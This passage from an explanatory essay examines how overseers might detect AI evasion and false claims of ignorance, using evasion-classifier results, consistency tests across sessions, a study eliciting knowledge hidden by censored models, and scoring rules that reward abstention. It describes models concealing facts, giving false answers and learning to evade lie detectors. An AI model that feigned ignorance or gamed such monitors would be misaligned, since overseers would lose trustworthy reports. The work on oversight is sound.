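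- A clear non-reply openly declines to answer, claims ignorance or asks for clarification.

The best program scored a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the three levels but only 0.68 on the nine labels. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran and Dinh, 2026) lists the organizers' revised figures for their own baseline program as 0.82 and 0.57. The scoring was also generous, because when annotators disagreed, a program got credit for matching any one of them.

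Most mistakes came from confusing ambivalent replies with clear ones. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes the program that came second. A version of it made 76 errors on 308 practice examples. It took an ambivalent reply for a clear one 42 times and did the reverse 22 times. Only two errors confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. Human annotators have the same difficulty. Thomas and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but 0.71 for telling clear replies from ambivalent ones.

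Hedging words cause some of the confusion. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, found that their program tended to misread direct answers as ambivalent when the speaker used tentative language, such as "I believe." Some of the other errors may involve answers that have no single correct label. Stefan and Nisioi (2026), in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, report that a program choosing among nine labels matched the majority of annotators in 58% of cases where all three agreed, but in only 32% of cases where one disagreed.

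Open admissions of ignorance are much easier to detect than subtle evasion. Tran and Dinh's best program recognized 88% of the replies that claimed ignorance but only 19% of the dodges. The first figure comes from only a handful of examples, because the test contained few clear non-replies of any kind. Still, if an overseer used a detector like this to penalize evasion, the penalty would fall mainly on speakers who openly say they don't know.

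In *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) sorted business executives' answers to financial analysts on earnings calls into direct, intermediate and fully evasive. Their best program had a macro-F1 of 84.9% on 1,000 test answers, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. It did well on fully evasive answers and worst on intermediate ones. About half of its 152 errors were direct answers that it marked as intermediate, typically because of hedging. For example, when an analyst asked whether something was still expected to occur, an executive said, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human label was "direct," but the program marked the answer as intermediate because the timing was vague.

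From these figures, an overseer could expect such programs to flag roughly a quarter of straight answers as at least partly evasive. The test set contained about 333 direct answers, and the program marked about 79 of them, or 24%, as intermediate. Kawada's program mislabeled 23 of 79 clear replies, or 29%. These programs were designed for the answers of presidents and executives, and they might do better or worse on those of AI models.

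Even a perfect detector of this kind would measure clarity rather than intent. Thomas and colleagues warn against using their labels to judge whether a politician is honest, and Ma and colleagues point out that evasion, unlike deception, need not involve false statements. A president could refuse to discuss a military operation either to protect soldiers or to hide a blunder, and could give the same reply and get the same label in both cases.

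### Testing whether a model really doesn't know

The content of a non-answer can give an overseer stronger evidence than its tone. "I don't know when the backup finished" is a claim about what the model knows, so the overseer can test it by asking about the backup in separate sessions that give the model no apparent reason to hide anything. If the model says 11:40 p.m. every time, its answers conflict with its claim of ignorance.

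A single answer wouldn't prove much, because the model could have guessed. Suppose a model that knows nothing about the backup picks one of ten equally likely times at random in each session. The probability that it picks the same time in all five of five sessions is:

10 × (1/10)⁵ = 1/10,000

For a yes-or-no question, the corresponding probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so the overseer should choose questions with many possible answers. Real models don't guess uniformly, though, and one might give the same time whenever it has no information. To rule this out, the overseer can ask the same question about an invented backup. If the model gives 11:40 p.m. for that one too, its answers reflect a guessing habit rather than knowledge.

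There is good evidence that models can have knowledge that doesn't appear in their ordinary answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers train them to censor sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse to answer, change the subject or give false information, but they sometimes answer correctly.

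The researchers chose 90 questions from a larger set that one such model, Qwen3-32B, had answered poorly. They then used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Two Qwen3 models answered each question ten times. The researchers counted a fact as revealed if a model stated it correctly more often than contradicting it.

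Answers from one of the two, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, included 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of honest behavior unrelated to the censored topics, its answers included 73%. The training examples couldn't have taught it the missing facts, so those facts must already have been stored in the model. Filling the conversation with 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions before asking about a censored topic worked well too. This method also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, although none of the methods eliminated false answers.

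A model may even be able to help detect its own untruthful answers. When the researchers showed censored models their own answers as though another model had written them, the models identified the untruthful ones nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. This supports the test's premise that a model may reveal information in one context even if it conceals it in another.

The study is less direct evidence about claims of ignorance, because the researchers measured refusals and false statements without counting "I don't know" separately. An answer that omits a fact doesn't deny knowing it, and some of the increase from 26% to 73% may have come from fuller answers. The retrained model is also, in a sense, a different model, so its answers are evidence of what the original knew but don't contradict the original's statements as directly as another answer from the original would.

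A claim of ignorance can also be sincere even if the model gives the answer elsewhere, because models may recall a fact under one wording of a question but not another. The overseer should therefore ask both versions repeatedly. If the model always gives the answer in the neutral version and always claims ignorance when the answer would be inconvenient, failed recall is an unlikely explanation.

The test doesn't flag open refusals, because "I can't discuss that" is consistent with knowing the answer. A model that has good reason to keep something confidential, such as protecting someone's privacy, can therefore refuse to answer without claiming to be ignorant.

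### What a flag is worth

Deception may be rare, in which case even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag honest sessions. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of 1,000 sessions are deceptive and that an evasion detector is right 75% of the time about deceptive and honest sessions alike:

- It flags 7.5 of the 10 deceptive sessions, on average.
- It flags 247.5 of the 990 honest sessions.

About 8 of the 255 flags, or 3%, are correct. The accuracy assumed here is hypothetical, but it is close to that of the classifier in the interrogation game at the Italian science festival. That classifier had the easier task of picking the deceiver out of a pair.

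Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag if the detector's errors are independent. Each flag from this detector triples the odds of deception, because it is three times as likely in a deceptive session as in an honest one. If the overseer starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a model is deceptive and flags it in five sessions, the odds become 243 to 99, or about 71%. But the errors probably aren't independent. A model with a cautious style will hedge in session after session for the same innocent reason, so five flags may be little more evidence of deception than one.

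A test that rarely flags honest models can be more useful even if it misses more of the dishonest ones. Suppose the test for false claims of ignorance catches only half of the deceptive sessions but wrongly flags just 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 5 deceptive sessions and about 10 honest ones, so about a third of its flags would be correct. Nobody has measured these rates for the test, but a model that doesn't know something should seldom give the same detailed answer repeatedly.

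The accuracy a flag needs also depends on how the overseer uses it. If the detector with 255 flags only prompts a follow-up question, as Burger recommended for lawyers, its roughly 247 false alarms do little harm. If each flag lowers a model's reward in training, the false alarms train the model to avoid honest caution. A detector can also lose its value once developers train against it. Cundy and Gleave found in 2025 that training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on how the training is set up.

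### Penalizing "I don't know" rewards guessing

If every non-answer counts against a model, it does better by guessing. Kalai and others made a similar argument about ordinary benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). As Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) summarize it in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, right-or-wrong grading penalizes a model as much for abstaining as for making something up. Even a model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains by guessing.

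A grader who knows the right answers can fix this by making wrong answers cost more than non-answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a non-answer earns nothing and a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is right with probability p should then expect this score from answering:

p − 3(1 − p)

The score is above zero only if p is greater than 75%, so a less confident model scores higher by abstaining. But like the proper scoring rules discussed earlier, this remedy works only for questions that somebody can eventually grade.

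Models differ widely in how often they guess. Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that the models would mostly be unable to answer. Each was about an invented person or organization, an event after the model's training, a very obscure fact, or a document from which the researchers had removed the answer. The overall score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, rewards holding back, avoiding flatly false answers, and having accurate confidence in the answers given. It ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

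An overseer who counted non-answers and hedges as evasion would rate GPT-5.4-mini far less evasive than Claude 4.5 Haiku, because GPT-5.4-mini gave an unqualified answer to 72% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku to just 14%. But only about 12% of GPT-5.4-mini's unqualified answers were right. It gave unqualified false answers to 63% of the questions, compared with 11% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

These percentages are approximate because a program classified the answers, and it was poor at recognizing hedges. In a sample of 560 answers that people also labeled, it underestimated how often models held back by about 14 percentage points on average. The underestimate was smaller for Claude models, so the real gap between these two models is probably narrower. The four Claude models still had the highest scores in the sample under the human labels. Two human annotators agreed very closely (kappa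 0.91), so the hedges weren't especially hard for people to recognize.

The researchers also put the missing answers back into some of the documents and asked the same questions again. In 95.8% of 3,624 such pairs, the model declined to answer when the answer was missing and gave it correctly when it was there. A model that always refused or always guessed would fail every pair.

An overseer could mix pairs like these into a longer interview to measure how often a model says "I don't know" when it has the information and when it doesn't. The overseer could then look for subjects on which the model claims ignorance more often than usual, which would be fairer than penalizing every such claim. This requires control questions that resemble the real ones closely enough that a dishonest model can't tell them apart.

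The study also gives a reason not to read too much into a model's stated confidence. After every question, the researchers asked how confident the model was and told it to report zero if it hadn't given an answer. When models declined to answer, they reported zero only 7% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Some reported 95% to 98% confidence, probably in their decision to decline. An overseer who compared the two replies mechanically would see a model claiming both to know the answer and not to know it.

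### What developers ask for

Developers try to write rules for their models that discourage evasion without discouraging honest doubt. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about how confident it is and generally to avoid being deliberately vague. The company adds that Claude can explicitly decline to answer without being vague.

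The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also tells its models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding important information, though they may keep some things confidential.

Both companies accept honest uncertainty, but an overseer would have trouble enforcing either set of rules with a consistency check. Anthropic's rule depends on whether vagueness is deliberate, which an overseer can't tell from the wording of an answer. In OpenAI's ranking, hedging lowers a right answer and raises a wrong one, so an overseer who can't grade the answer doesn't know whether to reward or penalize the hedge.

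The distinction between declining to answer and claiming not to know is easier to enforce. A developer can train a model to say "I won't answer that" when it is withholding something and "I don't know" only when it doesn't know. The overseer can then accept open refusals or ask a person to review them, and check claims of ignorance against what the model says in other sessions.
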